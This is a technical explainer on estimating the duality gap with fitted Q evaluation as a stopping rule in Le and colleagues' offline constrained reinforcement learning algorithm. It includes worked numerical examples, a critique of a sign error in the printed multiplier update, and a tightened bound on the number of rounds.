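# Estimating the duality gap with fitted Q evaluation: a stopping rule and safety certificate for offline constrained reinforcement learning

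## Constrained decisions, fixed data and the duality gap

Offline constrained reinforcement learning is the problem of learning a good policy, a rule for making decisions in sequence, from a fixed record of past decisions while keeping some costs under set limits. For instance, a team designing a driving controller may want a car that travels quickly and keeps to its lane, but have only logs of how earlier controllers drove. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gives an algorithm for this problem that runs as a game between a policy and a set of penalty weights on the limits. The algorithm stops when an estimate of the game's duality gap, computed from the same logs, falls to a chosen tolerance. In ordinary optimisation, a small duality gap proves that a solution is close to the best one. The estimated gap supports the same conclusion only to the extent that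 the estimates behind it are accurate, and judging that extent requires understanding the exact gap first.

### States, costs and logged transitions

The usual model for sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state x, the decision-maker picks an action a and incurs a cost c(x, a), and the system moves to a new state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The model also includes a distribution over starting states. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In the car-racing task on which Le and colleagues tested their algorithm, the state is an image of the track and the policy chooses among twelve combinations of steering, gas and brake.

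Costs that come later count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, and the main cost of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted costs:

C(π) = E[ c(x₀, a₀) + γ c(x₁, a₁) + γ² c(x₂, a₂) + … ]

A reward is simply a negative cost. The discount keeps the sum finite: with γ = 0.99 it cannot exceed 100 times the largest cost of a single step. Each limit has a per-step cost of its own, g(x, a), and the constraint cost G(π) adds it up in the same way. With several limits G(π) is a list with one entry for each, and so is τ, the list of the limits themselves. The problem is then to

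minimise C(π) over policies π, subject to G(π) ≤ τ.

Since G(π) is an expectation, a policy can meet its limit and still have bad runs. Suppose a run ends if the car crashes, and g is 1 on the step when the car crashes and 0 on every other step. Then G(π) ≤ 0.1 allows crashes as long as their discounted probability is at most 0.1.

Most of the theory works with the Q function of a policy. Q^π(x, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state x and following π from then on. It obeys a consistency condition: the cost from here equals the cost of this step plus γ times the expected cost from the next state. The Bellman operator of π turns the right-hand side of that condition into a map from functions to functions:

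(T^π Q)(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[ Q(x′, π(x′)) ]

The expectation is over the next state x′. Q^π is the only bounded function that T^π leaves unchanged, and repeated applications of T^π to any bounded function converge to it, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Averaging Q^π(x, π(x)) over the starting states gives C(π), and the same calculation with g in place of c gives G(π). The Bellman optimality operator replaces Q(x′, π(x′)) in T^π with the smallest value of Q(x′, a′) over all actions a′. The function it leaves unchanged is the Q function of the best policy.

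Anyone who knew the transition probabilities could compute all of this, at least in a small problem, but the offline learner does not know them. It has n records, each holding a state, the action an earlier policy took there, the costs of that step and the next state, and it cannot try other actions. Le and colleagues also allow that the earlier policies may have broken the limits, so copying past behaviour is not a safe fallback.

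### Putting a price on the limits

The classical way to handle a limit is to charge for breaking it. Give each limit a multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price per unit of violation, and define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ·(G(π) − τ).

When the multipliers λ are fixed, the term λ·τ is a constant, so minimising L over policies amounts to minimising the discounted sum of a single combined cost, c + λ·g, with no separate constraints. Any method for ordinary offline reinforcement learning can do this. The difficulty is in choosing the multipliers, because the policy violates the limits if they are too low and is more cautious than the limits require if they are too high.

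Suppose an adversary sets the prices after seeing the policy. Against a policy that meets every limit, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, and the Lagrangian equals C(π). Against a policy that breaks a limit, the adversary can raise that price without end. The policy that does best against such an adversary is therefore π*, the cheapest policy within the limits, and the value of the contest is C(π*). Now reverse the order, so that the prices come first and the policy answers them. The result can only be lower. For any λ ≥ 0,

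min over π of L(π, λ) ≤ L(π*, λ) ≤ C(π*),

where the second step holds because G(π*) − τ is nowhere positive. This is weak duality. It needs nothing special about the policies or the costs, and it means that every list of prices yields a lower bound on the best achievable cost, before anyone knows what that cost is.

Even the best of these lower bounds may be below the best achievable cost. Suppose there is one limit, τ = 0.5, and only two policies, a fast one with C = 0 and G = 1 and a slow one with C = 1 and G = 0. Only the slow policy meets the limit, so the best achievable cost is 1. At multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is 0.5λ for the fast policy and 1 − 0.5λ for the slow one. The smaller of the two is largest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. The best lower bound is therefore 0.5, and further search over λ cannot reduce the gap below 0.5.

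Mixture policies close the duality gap. A mixture policy draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout, so its expected costs are weighted averages of its members' costs. Choosing fast or slow with equal probability gives C = 0.5 and G = 0.5, which meets the limit and matches the lower bound. If we plot each policy as a point, with its violation on one axis and its main cost on the other, mixing fills in the space between the points and makes the set convex. A convex set has a supporting line at its best permitted point, and the slope of that line gives the Lagrange multiplier.

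Le and colleagues therefore let their algorithm return a mixture, and they place no restriction on the individual policies in it. This weakens the safety guarantee, because the limit now holds only on average over the random draw of a policy. In the coin-toss mixture, half the runs follow a policy whose constraint cost is double the limit. Le and colleagues suggest that a user who wants a single policy can pick one from the mixture by its estimated costs, but the duality argument applies only to the mixture as a whole.

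The supporting line could still be vertical, which would correspond to an infinite Lagrange multiplier. Slater's condition excludes this case by requiring that some policy satisfy every limit strictly, with G(π) < τ. If such a policy has cost C₀ and stays at least s below each limit, the best multipliers sum to at most (C₀ − C(π*))/s. A larger sum would push that policy's Lagrangian value below C(π*), which the lower bound already reaches. In the example, the slow policy gives (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, which is the multiplier found above. With mixtures and Slater's condition, the best lower bound equals C(π*), which is called strong duality. Le and colleagues assume Slater's condition and remark that raising τ by a tiny amount restores it where it fails.

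### The gap as a certificate

Under strong duality, the constrained problem becomes a two-player zero-sum game. One player picks a policy to minimize L, the other picks λ to maximize it, and the order in which they move does not affect the resulting value. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the policy player's mixture of policies solves the constrained problem.

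An iterative algorithm that approaches the equilibrium needs a stopping rule. Stopping when progress slows is common, but slow progress doesn't show that the algorithm is near the optimum. Duality gives a better test by bounding the best cost from both sides. The cost of any solution that satisfies the constraints is an upper bound, and any choice of nonnegative Lagrange multipliers gives a lower bound. If a solution satisfies the constraints at a cost of 10.3 and some multipliers give a lower bound of 10.1, the solution is within 0.2 of the best cost, even if the best cost is unknown. This guarantee is called a certificate because anyone can recompute both numbers without trusting the algorithm that produced them.

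The argument depends on both numbers being true bounds. In ordinary optimisation they are, provided the cost formulas are known and the minimisation is exact. Even there, the quantity a user cares about may differ from the one an algorithm can compute. *The smoothed duality gap as a stopping criterion* considers convex problems with linear equality constraints. It treats the distance from the optimum together with the constraint error as uncomputable, and works out the conditions under which several computable criteria, including duality gaps, accurately detect an optimal solution.

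In a constrained game the candidate is usually a mixture that still breaks some limit slightly, so its main cost alone is no longer an upper bound. The remedy is to cap the total price at a bound B and to take the largest Lagrangian value that the adversary can reach within the cap. For a mixture π that value is C(π) if every limit holds, and C(π) plus B times the worst violation if not. Subtract the smallest Lagrangian value over all policies at the current prices λ, and the result is the true gap. If it is at most ω, then

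C(π) ≤ max over λ′ of L(π, λ′) ≤ min over π′ of L(π′, λ) + ω ≤ C(π*) + ω,

and the mixture costs at most ω more than the best permitted policy. Keeping the violation term in the same chain shows that the worst violation is at most (C(π*) − C(π) + ω)/B.

The division by B matters because a small gap is informative about violation only when B, the cap on the Lagrange multipliers, is large. This holds even when every number in the calculation is exact. In the two-policy example, a mixture that goes fast 60 per cent of the time has C = 0.4 and exceeds the limit by 0.1. With B = 1 and the multiplier at 1, its gap is zero. With B = 10 and the same multiplier, its gap is 0.9, which is more than any reasonable tolerance.

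### From averaged play to fair classification

The method for driving the gap down comes from work on repeated games. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) studied a player who faces the same table of losses in every round. The player gives each option a weight and plays the options in proportion to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of each option that would have lost by a factor below 1, using a smaller factor for a larger loss. Over T rounds with n options, the player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by at most Δ, which shrinks roughly as √(ln n / T), whatever the opponent does. Learning theorists call this having no regret. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999), which Le and colleagues cite for the game view of their problem, gives a similar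 guarantee and also presents the method as a way to approximately solve a game.

A no-regret guarantee also bounds the duality gap if the opponent chooses the reply that maximizes the player's loss in every round. The player's average loss is then at least what the player's averaged strategy would lose to its worst opponent. By the no-regret guarantee, that average loss is at most Δ above the least that any strategy could lose to the opponent's averaged play. The duality gap of the averaged strategies is that worst-case loss minus that least loss, so it is at most Δ. The averaging is essential because the individual policies may never settle. In the two-policy example, the best reply is the fast policy when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1 and the slow policy when it is above 1, so successive policies may keep switching between the two forever while their average settles near the coin toss.

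Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, built this scheme into a learning procedure with an explicit stopping test. The procedure aims for the most accurate classifier that respects a fairness limit such as demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in every protected group. Its Lagrangian is the classification error plus a weighted sum of the amounts by which the classifier exceeds the fairness limits, where the weights sum to at most B. In each round, a multiplicative rule raises the weights on the limits that the last classifier broke. An ordinary learning algorithm, run on reweighted examples, then returns the best classifier for the new weights. The output is a randomised classifier, the counterpart of a mixture policy.

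After every round, the procedure computes how much each side could gain by switching from its average play, the average classifier or the average weights, to its best reply. It stops when the larger of the two gains is at most ν, a condition Agarwal and colleagues call a ν-approximate saddle point. Le and colleagues instead compare the sum of the two gains with their tolerance ω. When ω = ν, their test is slightly stricter, because passing Agarwal and colleagues' test ensures only that the sum is at most 2ν.

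Agarwal and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier's error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair classifier and that its violation is at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus a sampling term in each case. The second bound has the same form as the one derived above, with 1 as the most that breaking a limit could save, because classification error lies between 0 and 1. The sampling term typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, counting only those in the groups concerned when the limit is a fairness limit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let ν fall and B rise as the data grow, at a pace that keeps the optimisation error from dominating the sampling error. The method is now in the Fairlearn toolkit, where, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of infosheets on bias mitigation, the underlying learner needs only a function to fit a model and a function to predict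 with it.

The test is easy to trust in that setting because the procedure measures the error and the violations by running the classifier on the training examples and counting. When a lender changes its approval rule, the incomes and payment histories of the applicants already in its file stay the same, so the lender can check directly how any new rule would have treated them. If future applicants come from the same population, the counts differ from the true rates only through sampling error, which the theory bounds. Held-out data can provide a further check, and Agarwal and colleagues held out a quarter of each of the four data sets in their experiments.

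Le and colleagues name this work as their inspiration. They kept the game, the cap B and the multiplicative rule for the weights, but replaced classifier training with offline reinforcement learning. The counting step no longer works in this setting, because a policy's actions influence which states come next. If earlier drivers braked before every bend, the log has no record of a car entering a bend at speed. Adding up the lane-keeping cost in the log then gives those drivers' constraint cost, not the new policy's. Estimating C(π) and G(π) for a policy that did not generate the data is called off-policy evaluation. Le and colleagues use fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which estimates a policy's cost by repeated regression on the logged transitions. Its accuracy depends on what the log covers and on which functions the regression can represent.

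The algorithm uses these estimates to update the multipliers and to compute both ends of the gap, so an error in them can shrink the computed gap even when the policy has not improved. The earlier mixture, which goes fast 60 per cent of the time, has a gap of 0.9 when B = 10. If the evaluation put the fast policy's constraint cost at five-sixths when it is 1, the mixture would appear to meet its limit exactly. The computed gap would drop to about 0.07, although the mixture would still exceed the limit by 0.1.

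## How the algorithm computes the gap and decides to stop

Le and colleagues first describe their method as a template that can use any procedure for learning a policy from fixed data for a single cost, and any no-regret rule for updating the multipliers. The template is guaranteed to stop if the learning procedure always returns the best policy and the user can compute both ends of the gap exactly. Neither is possible with logged data, so the version they run, Algorithm 2, specifies both procedures and tests an estimated gap instead of the true one. Later work has kept the general primal-dual approach, which works on the policy and the multipliers together. Hong and Tewari (2025), for example, propose another such algorithm for offline constrained problems.

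The user of Algorithm 2 supplies the log, the bound B on the total of the multipliers, a step size η, the tolerance ω and a class F of functions for the regressions, such as neural networks of a given shape. Below, a hat marks an estimate, so Ĉ(π) is the estimate of C(π). A bar marks an average over the rounds so far, and m is the number of limits. Every multiplier starts at B/(m + 1). Round t then goes as follows:

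1. Learn a policy π_t by fitted Q iteration (FQI) on the combined cost c + λ_t·g.
2. Estimate Ĉ(π_t) and each constraint cost Ĝ_i(π_t) by FQE.
3. Average the policies, their estimated costs and the multipliers over rounds 1 to t. This gives the mixture π̄_t, the estimates Ĉ(π̄_t) and Ĝ(π̄_t), and λ̄_t.
4. Learn another policy, π̃_t, by FQI on c + λ̄_t·g, and estimate its costs by FQE.
5. Compute an upper value from the mixture and a lower value from π̃_t.
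6. If the upper value minus the lower value is at most ω, return the mixture and stop.
7. Otherwise update the multipliers and start the next round.

As printed, the loop has no limit on the number of rounds, so the test in step 6 is the only way out.

### What the regressions fit

FQI looks for the policy with the smallest discounted sum of c + λ_t·g by approximating that policy's Q function. It starts with an arbitrary function Q₀ from F and makes K passes over the log. In each pass, it gives every record a target equal to its c + λ_t·g plus γ times the previous function's lowest value over actions in the next state. It then fits a new function to the targets by least squares, with the logged state and action as inputs. The learned policy takes the action with the smallest Q_K in each state.

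FQE runs the same loop for a fixed policy π. Since there is nothing to optimise, the target uses the value of the action π would take instead of the minimum over actions.

| | FQI | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which policy has the lowest combined cost? | What does policy π cost? |
| Inputs to the regression | Logged state and action (x_i, a_i) | Logged state and action (x_i, a_i) |
| Target in pass k | y_i = c_i + λ·g_i + γ min over a of Q_{k−1}(x′_i, a) | y_i = c_i + γ Q_{k−1}(x′_i, π(x′_i)) |
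| Result | The policy that picks the action with the smallest Q_K(x, a) | Ĉ(π), the average of Q_K(x, π(x)) over starting states |

FQE estimates each constraint cost by running again with that constraint's g_i in place of c_i, so evaluating a policy takes m + 1 runs.

Suppose a record shows a step with c = 1 and g = 0, γ = 0.9, and the previous function values the next state at 2 for accelerating and 3 for braking. The FQI target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the policy under evaluation would brake there, the FQE target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The action that the logged driver took in that next state affects neither number. FQE can evaluate a policy that nobody has driven because it looks up the action π would take in x′_i and uses the previous function's value for that action. If the log contains few records of that action in similar states, though, the regression has to extrapolate that value.

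Le and colleagues could have used other estimators here. Importance weighting weights each logged outcome by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old one. It is unbiased but often has high variance. Other methods fit a model of the costs and transitions and evaluate the policy in that model, which lowers the variance but can introduce bias. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches, and Le and colleagues note that FQE can supply the regression part. FQE doesn't need a transition model or probabilities for the logged actions.

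### The two ends of the gap

A small example with exact values shows how steps 3 to 6 work. There is one limit, τ = 0.1, and the bound is B = 10. Policy A has a cost of C = 0.2 but breaks the limit, with G = 0.3. Policy B has a higher cost, C = 0.5, but stays within the limit, with G = 0.05. A mixture that plays A with probability p has G = 0.05 + 0.25p, so the limit allows p up to 0.2. The best permitted mixture therefore has p = 0.2 and a cost of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44. At multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is 0.2 + 0.2λ for A and 0.5 − 0.05λ for B. The two are equal at λ = 1.2, where both are 0.44, so 1.2 is the optimal multiplier.

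Step 3 requires no regression, because the algorithm only averages numbers it already has. But it must store every learned policy, because the mixture draws from all of them with equal probability, including those from early rounds, when the multipliers were far from their best values.

The upper value, the adversary's best result against the mixture, takes no search to find, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ: each unit of weight on limit i adds Ĝ_i(π̄_t) − τ_i. The adversary does best by putting the whole of B on the limit with the largest estimated violation, or no weight on any limit if the mixture appears to meet them all. The upper value is therefore

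U_t = Ĉ(π̄_t) + B · max(0, Ĝ₁(π̄_t) − τ₁, …, Ĝ_m(π̄_t) − τ_m).

Only the largest violation affects the upper value, so a mixture that breaks two limits by 0.01 each has the same upper value as one with the same main cost that breaks a single limit by 0.01. Which violation is largest can depend on the units. In the car-racing task, one constraint counts steps with braking and the other adds up distances from the centre of the lane, so measuring distance in different units could change the result. A user who cares equally about both limits has to rescale the costs before running the algorithm.

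The lower value should be the smallest Lagrangian that any policy can reach at the average multipliers. The algorithm approximates it with the policy from step 4:

ℓ_t = Ĉ(π̃_t) + λ̄_t·(Ĝ(π̃_t) − τ).

The estimated gap is U_t − ℓ_t.

Suppose that after several rounds the mixture plays A 25 per cent of the time and the average multiplier is 1. The mixture's main cost is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425, and its constraint cost is 0.1125, which exceeds the limit by 0.0125. The upper value is 0.425 + 10 × 0.0125 = 0.55. At multiplier 1 the Lagrangian is 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B, so the lower value is 0.40 and the gap is 0.15. The algorithm would return this mixture if ω were 0.2 and continue if ω were 0.1.

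From these numbers, a user who did not know the best cost could conclude that it lies between 0.40 and 0.55. The true value is 0.44, so the mixture accounts for 0.11 of the gap and the multiplier for 0.04. The mixture's own main cost is 0.425, which is below the best permitted cost only because the mixture breaks the limit. Multiplying this small violation by 10 produces most of the gap. With ω set to the actual gap of 0.15, the violation bound from the previous section, (C(π*) − C(π) + ω)/B, is 0.0165, compared with a true violation of 0.0125.

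Le and colleagues let the user choose ω. The exponentiated-gradient code in Fairlearn can set its threshold for the gap automatically, based on the statistical uncertainty in measuring classification error. The same reasoning applies to offline reinforcement learning, because reducing the gap far below the error in the estimates used to compute it gains little. But it is harder to apply there, because the error of FQE is much harder to measure than the sampling error of a count.

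### The extra coordinate

The description above lets the adversary choose multipliers that add up to less than B, but the multiplicative update rule rescales them after every round to add up to exactly B. Le and colleagues therefore add an artificial constraint with a cost of zero and a limit of zero. Its multiplier is B minus the sum of the others, so the real multipliers can add up to less than B. The artificial constraint adds nothing to the combined cost in FQI or to the Lagrangian, so it affects the policies only by letting the real multipliers fall. The zero in the formula for the upper value also comes from this constraint.

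Without this coordinate, the stopping rule would fail even with exact values. In the example, the only multiplier would stay at 10. Policy B would be the best reply in every round, since its Lagrangian at 10 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, against 2.2 for A. The upper value for B would also be 0, because the adversary would have to put its whole budget on a limit that B already meets. The gap would be zero in the first round, so the algorithm would stop and return B at a cost of 0.5, although a permitted mixture has a cost of 0.44. With the extra coordinate, the upper value for B is 0.5 and the gap at a multiplier of 10 is 0.5, so the algorithm correctly continues.

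### The second FQI run

Step 4 requires an additional FQI run, which takes a lot of computation, and the algorithm could find a lower bound without it. In each round, π_t is meant to minimise the Lagrangian at λ_t. The average of these minima is never higher than the minimum at the average multiplier, so it is also a valid lower bound, but often a loose one. Suppose the multiplier was 0 in one round and 2 in the next, and the minima were 0.2, from policy A, and 0.4, from policy B. Their average is 0.3, while solving again at the average multiplier of 1 gives 0.4. The additional run raises the lower bound by 0.1, so the algorithm can detect a good mixture sooner.

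However, the lower value is correct only if FQI finds the best policy, which it may not. Any other policy has a higher Lagrangian, so poor learning in step 4 always makes the lower value too high and the gap too small. In the example, if FQI returned B instead of A at multiplier 1, the lower value would be 0.45 and the gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.10, even with every cost estimated exactly. An algorithm with a tolerance of 0.12 would then stop too early.

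It can even make the estimated gap negative, although the true gap never is, because the upper value is at least the mixture's Lagrangian at the average multipliers and the minimum over policies is at most that. A negative gap means that π̃_t has a worse FQE estimate than the mixture it should beat, but the test would still count this as a pass. Algorithm 2 does not guard against this, but could by evaluating the Lagrangian at λ̄_t for every earlier policy as well as for π̃_t and taking the smallest value. The costs of the earlier policies are already stored from step 2, so this adds no regressions. It also rules out a negative estimated gap, since the best member of a mixture is at least as good as the average over its members. In the example, it would find policy A and restore the lower value to 0.40.

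### The work in each round

One run of FQI takes K regressions, and so does one run of FQE. Each round includes two runs of FQI, for π_t and π̃_t, and m + 1 runs of FQE on each of the two policies. The total is

2K + 2(m + 1)K = 2(m + 2)K regressions per round.

The car-racing task has two constraints, so each round takes 8K regressions, where K is the number of passes, and each regression trains a convolutional neural network on images. K cannot be very small. If the regressions were exact, each pass would multiply the error of the arbitrary starting function by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, it takes 90 passes to bring that error below 1 per cent of its initial size, so a round would need 720 regressions.

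Exactly half of the work, (m + 2)K regressions, serves only to check the gap. The multiplier update uses the estimates for π_t and nothing from step 4, so a user could run the check every tenth round and save 45 per cent of the computation, but the algorithm might then stop up to nine rounds late. The check could also use fewer regressions, because the lower value depends only on the combined cost of π̃_t. One run of FQE on c + λ̄_t·g estimates that cost directly, whereas Algorithm 2 makes m + 1 separate runs. The two estimates agree up to regression error, and the change would reduce the car-racing total from 8K regressions to 6K. Le and colleagues say their implementation follows the steps as written, and they suggest noisier updates that need less computation as future work for very large problems.

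Fairlearn has an option that speeds up the search differently. After each round, it solves for the best mixture of all the classifiers found so far instead of weighting them equally. Algorithm 2 could do the same with its stored cost estimates, again without new regressions. Once both policies in the example had appeared, this step would immediately find the mixture with 20 per cent A and the multiplier 1.2, and the gap would be zero. The drawback is that weights chosen to minimise estimated cost will favour policies whose costs FQE underestimates.

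### Updating the multipliers

If the test fails, the algorithm changes the multipliers by the exponentiated-gradient rule, a multiplicative update of the kind that Agarwal and colleagues used for fair classification. Let z_i = Ĝ_i(π_t) − τ_i be the estimated violation of limit i by the latest policy, with z = 0 for the extra coordinate. The rule multiplies each λ_i by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to B:

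λ_{t+1,i} = B · λ_{t,i} e^{η z_i} / Σ_j λ_{t,j} e^{η z_j}.

If the latest policy breaks limit i, then z_i > 0, so the limit's multiplier rises relative to the extra coordinate and the next FQI run penalizes breaking that limit more heavily. If the policy stays strictly within the limit, then z_i < 0 and the multiplier falls relative to the extra coordinate. Because every multiplier starts at the same value and the update factors multiply together, λ_{t+1,i} is proportional to e^{η t v_i}, where v_i is the estimated violation of limit i by the whole mixture. The multipliers therefore depend on the mixture's average violations, even though each update uses only one policy.

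The step size η has to suit the scale of the constraint costs. Le and colleagues set it to 50 in a grid world where the constraint cost is the probability of falling into a hole, and to 0.01 in car racing, where braking steps and distances add up to much larger numbers.

Le and colleagues print the formula above with a minus sign in the exponent, e^{−η z_i}, in both the conference paper and the longer technical report. That sign would lower the multiplier on a limit when the policy breaks the limit and raise it when the policy stays well within the limit. The method needs the opposite, because the multiplier player is trying to maximise the Lagrangian. This follows from the paper's own definition of a no-regret rule, which requires the multipliers to do nearly as well as the fixed λ with the largest total Lagrangian. The convergence proof uses that inequality. The minus sign probably comes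 from textbooks, which usually state exponentiated gradient for a player who minimises a loss, for whom it is correct. It would also be correct here if z stood for the amount of room left under the limit.

The table uses exact values to show how the sign affects the example, starting from a multiplier of 5 with η = 2. The last column repeats the run with the printed minus sign.

| Rounds | Share of A in the mixture | Average multiplier | Upper value | Lower value | Gap | Gap with the minus sign |
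|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0% | 3.91 | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.304 |
| 50 | 12% | 2.03 | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.065 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 16% | 1.73 | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.038 | 0.464 |

With the plus sign, B is the best reply for the first twenty rounds, and its spare room under the limit lowers the multiplier. In round 21 the multiplier drops below 1.2 and A becomes the best reply. A's violation pushes the multiplier back up, and from then on one round of A alternates with four rounds of B, which is the optimal ratio. With the minus sign, B's spare room raises the multiplier towards 10, A is never the best reply, and the gap grows towards 0.5. We could detect the mistake from the stopping test in this case, because the gap would never fall to a reasonable tolerance.

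In Le and colleagues' grid-world experiment, the estimated gap falls quickly towards zero, which suggests that their program moved the multipliers in the right direction and that the error is only in the printed formula. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should use the plus sign. Le and colleagues link their code from the project's web page.

An alternative version of the algorithm in the technical report has the same sign error. It updates the multipliers by gradient steps, which add or subtract a multiple of the violation instead of multiplying by a factor as exponentiated gradient does, and it limits the Euclidean length of λ to B. The multipliers start at zero, so subtracting the violation of a broken limit makes its multiplier negative, and the next policy is then rewarded for breaking that limit. Correcting the sign does not fully repair this version, because the printed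 rule shrinks λ when it becomes too long but does not stop its entries from going below zero. A limit with room to spare would then end up with a negative multiplier, so an implementation must also reset negative entries to zero.

This version also returns a single policy instead of a mixture. Each of its policies comes from a vector of weights on fixed features, and the algorithm averages these vectors to get the policy it returns. However, it estimates costs by averaging over the separate policies. A policy built from averaged weights can behave unlike any of those policies, so the estimated gap is for a mixture that the algorithm does not return. Algorithm 2 avoids this problem by returning the mixture itself.

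The gap in the table would not reach zero even with the correct sign, exact costs and unlimited rounds. The multiplier cycles between about 1.2 and 1.7, its average settles near 1.43 rather than 1.2, and the gap levels off at about 0.011. A smaller step size η narrows the cycle and lowers the final gap, but the multiplier then takes longer to come down from its starting value of 5. A smaller tolerance therefore requires both a smaller η and more rounds.

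## Proof that the estimated gap falls below the tolerance

Le and colleagues prove in two steps that the loop stops. Proposition 3.1 covers the general template, with exact values and any no-regret rule for the multipliers. Theorem 4.1 covers Algorithm 2 and gives a number of rounds within which it stops. Both results formalize the no-regret argument from repeated games and assume that each new policy is the best response to the current multipliers.

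### From low regret to a small gap

The regret of the multiplier player after T rounds is

Regret_T = max over λ of Σ_t L(π_t, λ) − Σ_t L(π_t, λ_t),

where λ ranges over all multipliers that sum to at most B. The main costs appear in both sums and cancel, so regret depends only on the violations. Suppose B = 10, and in two rounds the policies miss a single limit by 0.2 and −0.05 while the multiplier is 1 and then 3. The multipliers used collect 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. A multiplier fixed at 10 would have collected 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, so the regret is 1.45. A no-regret rule drives Regret_T/T to zero as T grows, whatever the policies do.

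Proposition 3.1 starts from the upper end of the gap and works down to the lower end:

1. The mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its members' Lagrangians, so the upper value is the largest value over λ of (1/T) Σ_t L(π_t, λ).
2. By the definition of regret, this equals (1/T) Σ_t L(π_t, λ_t) + Regret_T/T.
3. Each π_t minimises the Lagrangian at λ_t. Replacing every π_t with any one policy π therefore cannot lower the sum, and the upper value is at most (1/T) Σ_t L(π, λ_t) + Regret_T/T.
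4. The Lagrangian is also linear in λ, so the average over rounds is the value at the average multipliers, and the bound becomes L(π, λ̄_T) + Regret_T/T.

Since π can be any policy, we can choose the one that minimizes the Lagrangian at λ̄_T, and this minimum is the lower value. The gap is therefore at most Regret_T/T, so a no-regret rule eventually brings it below any positive ω. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) applies the same template and argument to a constrained problem with uncertainty about the environment.

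### The number of rounds

Theorem 4.1 needs a regret bound for the exponentiated-gradient rule. The standard proof tracks a sum W with one term for each of the m limits and one for the extra coordinate. The term for limit i is e^{ηS_i}, where S_i is the limit's total violation so far, and the multipliers are B times each term's share of W. At the start W = m + 1. In each round, log W grows by at most η times the share-weighted average violation, plus η²Ḡ², where Ḡ (a bound, despite the bar) is the largest possible size of a violation. But log W can never be less than ηS_i for any i. Comparing the two facts and multiplying by B/η gives

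Regret_T ≤ B log(m + 1)/η + ηBḠ²T.

The first term comes from starting with equal multipliers, and the second comes from adjusting them after each policy. A larger step size η lowers the first term and raises the second.

Le and colleagues apply this bound twice. They show that the upper value is at most Regret_T/T above the mixture's Lagrangian at the average multipliers, and that the lower value is at most Regret_T/T below it. Adding the two gives the theorem:

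estimated gap ≤ 2B log(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ².

The second term does not shrink with T, so η has to be small enough for the tolerance. With η = ω/(4Ḡ²B) that term equals ω/2, and the first falls to ω/2 after

T = 16B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ω² rounds.

For one limit with B = 30, Ḡ = 1 and ω = 0.1, this is about 998,000 rounds with a step size η of about 0.0008, whereas Le and colleagues set η to 50 in their grid world. If each regression loop makes 90 passes, each round takes 540 regressions and the whole run would take about 540 million regressions.

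The count grows slowly with the number of limits, increasing by a factor of less than seven when going from one limit to a hundred. B and the tolerance ω affect it much more. Halving ω quadruples the count, and raising B tenfold, which a user might do to tighten the bound on violations, multiplies it by a hundred.

The count also grows with the square of Ḡ. Le and colleagues introduce Ḡ as the largest constraint cost of a single step, but the regret bound requires the largest violation over a whole discounted run. With γ = 0.95, a cost of up to 1 per step can total 20, which would raise the count 400-fold. Ḡ = 1 suits the grid world because a run there ends as soon as the agent falls into a hole.

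The factor 2 in the theorem is unnecessary. Le and colleagues do not remark on this, but it follows from their own Proposition 3.1, whose argument uses regret only once. Putting the exponentiated-gradient bound into that argument gives

estimated gap ≤ B log(m + 1)/(ηT) + ηBḠ².

With η = ω/(2Ḡ²B), the gap now falls to ω within 4B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ω² rounds, a quarter of the original number. In the numerical case, this is about 250,000 rounds at a step size of about 0.0017. Keeping the original step size still cuts the count to a third of the original. The doubling probably comes from Agarwal and colleagues' proof, which bounds each player's possible gain separately by one regret term. That is enough for their test, which checks only the larger gain. Their count has the same form, 4B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ν² in the present notation, so Le and colleagues' stricter test on the sum needs no more rounds.

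Even the improved count is a worst case. In the example from the previous section, policy A has a cost of 0.2 and exceeds the limit by 0.2, policy B has a cost of 0.5 and is 0.05 below the limit, and the bound is 10. For ω = 0.1, the theorem uses η = 0.0625 and guarantees a stop within 4,436 rounds. With exact values, the algorithm stops after about 900. The improved argument allows η = 0.125 and guarantees a stop within 1,109 rounds, and the algorithm stops after about 450.

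### Where FQI breaks the argument

Algorithm 2 computes the gap from FQE estimates, so the proof of Theorem 4.1 replaces L with the estimated Lagrangian L̂(π, λ) = Ĉ(π) + λ·(Ĝ(π) − τ). Most of the argument still holds even if the estimates are poor. L̂ is linear in λ because the algorithm estimates each cost separately, and linear in the mixture because the algorithm averages the members' estimates. The regret bound holds for any sequence of numbers within the assumed range.

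The best-response step, however, now requires π_t to have the smallest estimated Lagrangian of all policies at λ_t, and FQI does not ensure this. FQI returns the policy that looks best under its own Q function and never uses the FQE estimates, which have different errors. Another policy may well have a lower FQE estimate, for example because it leads to states with few records, where the regression happens to predict low costs. Minimising the estimate would require searching over policies and running FQE on each candidate.

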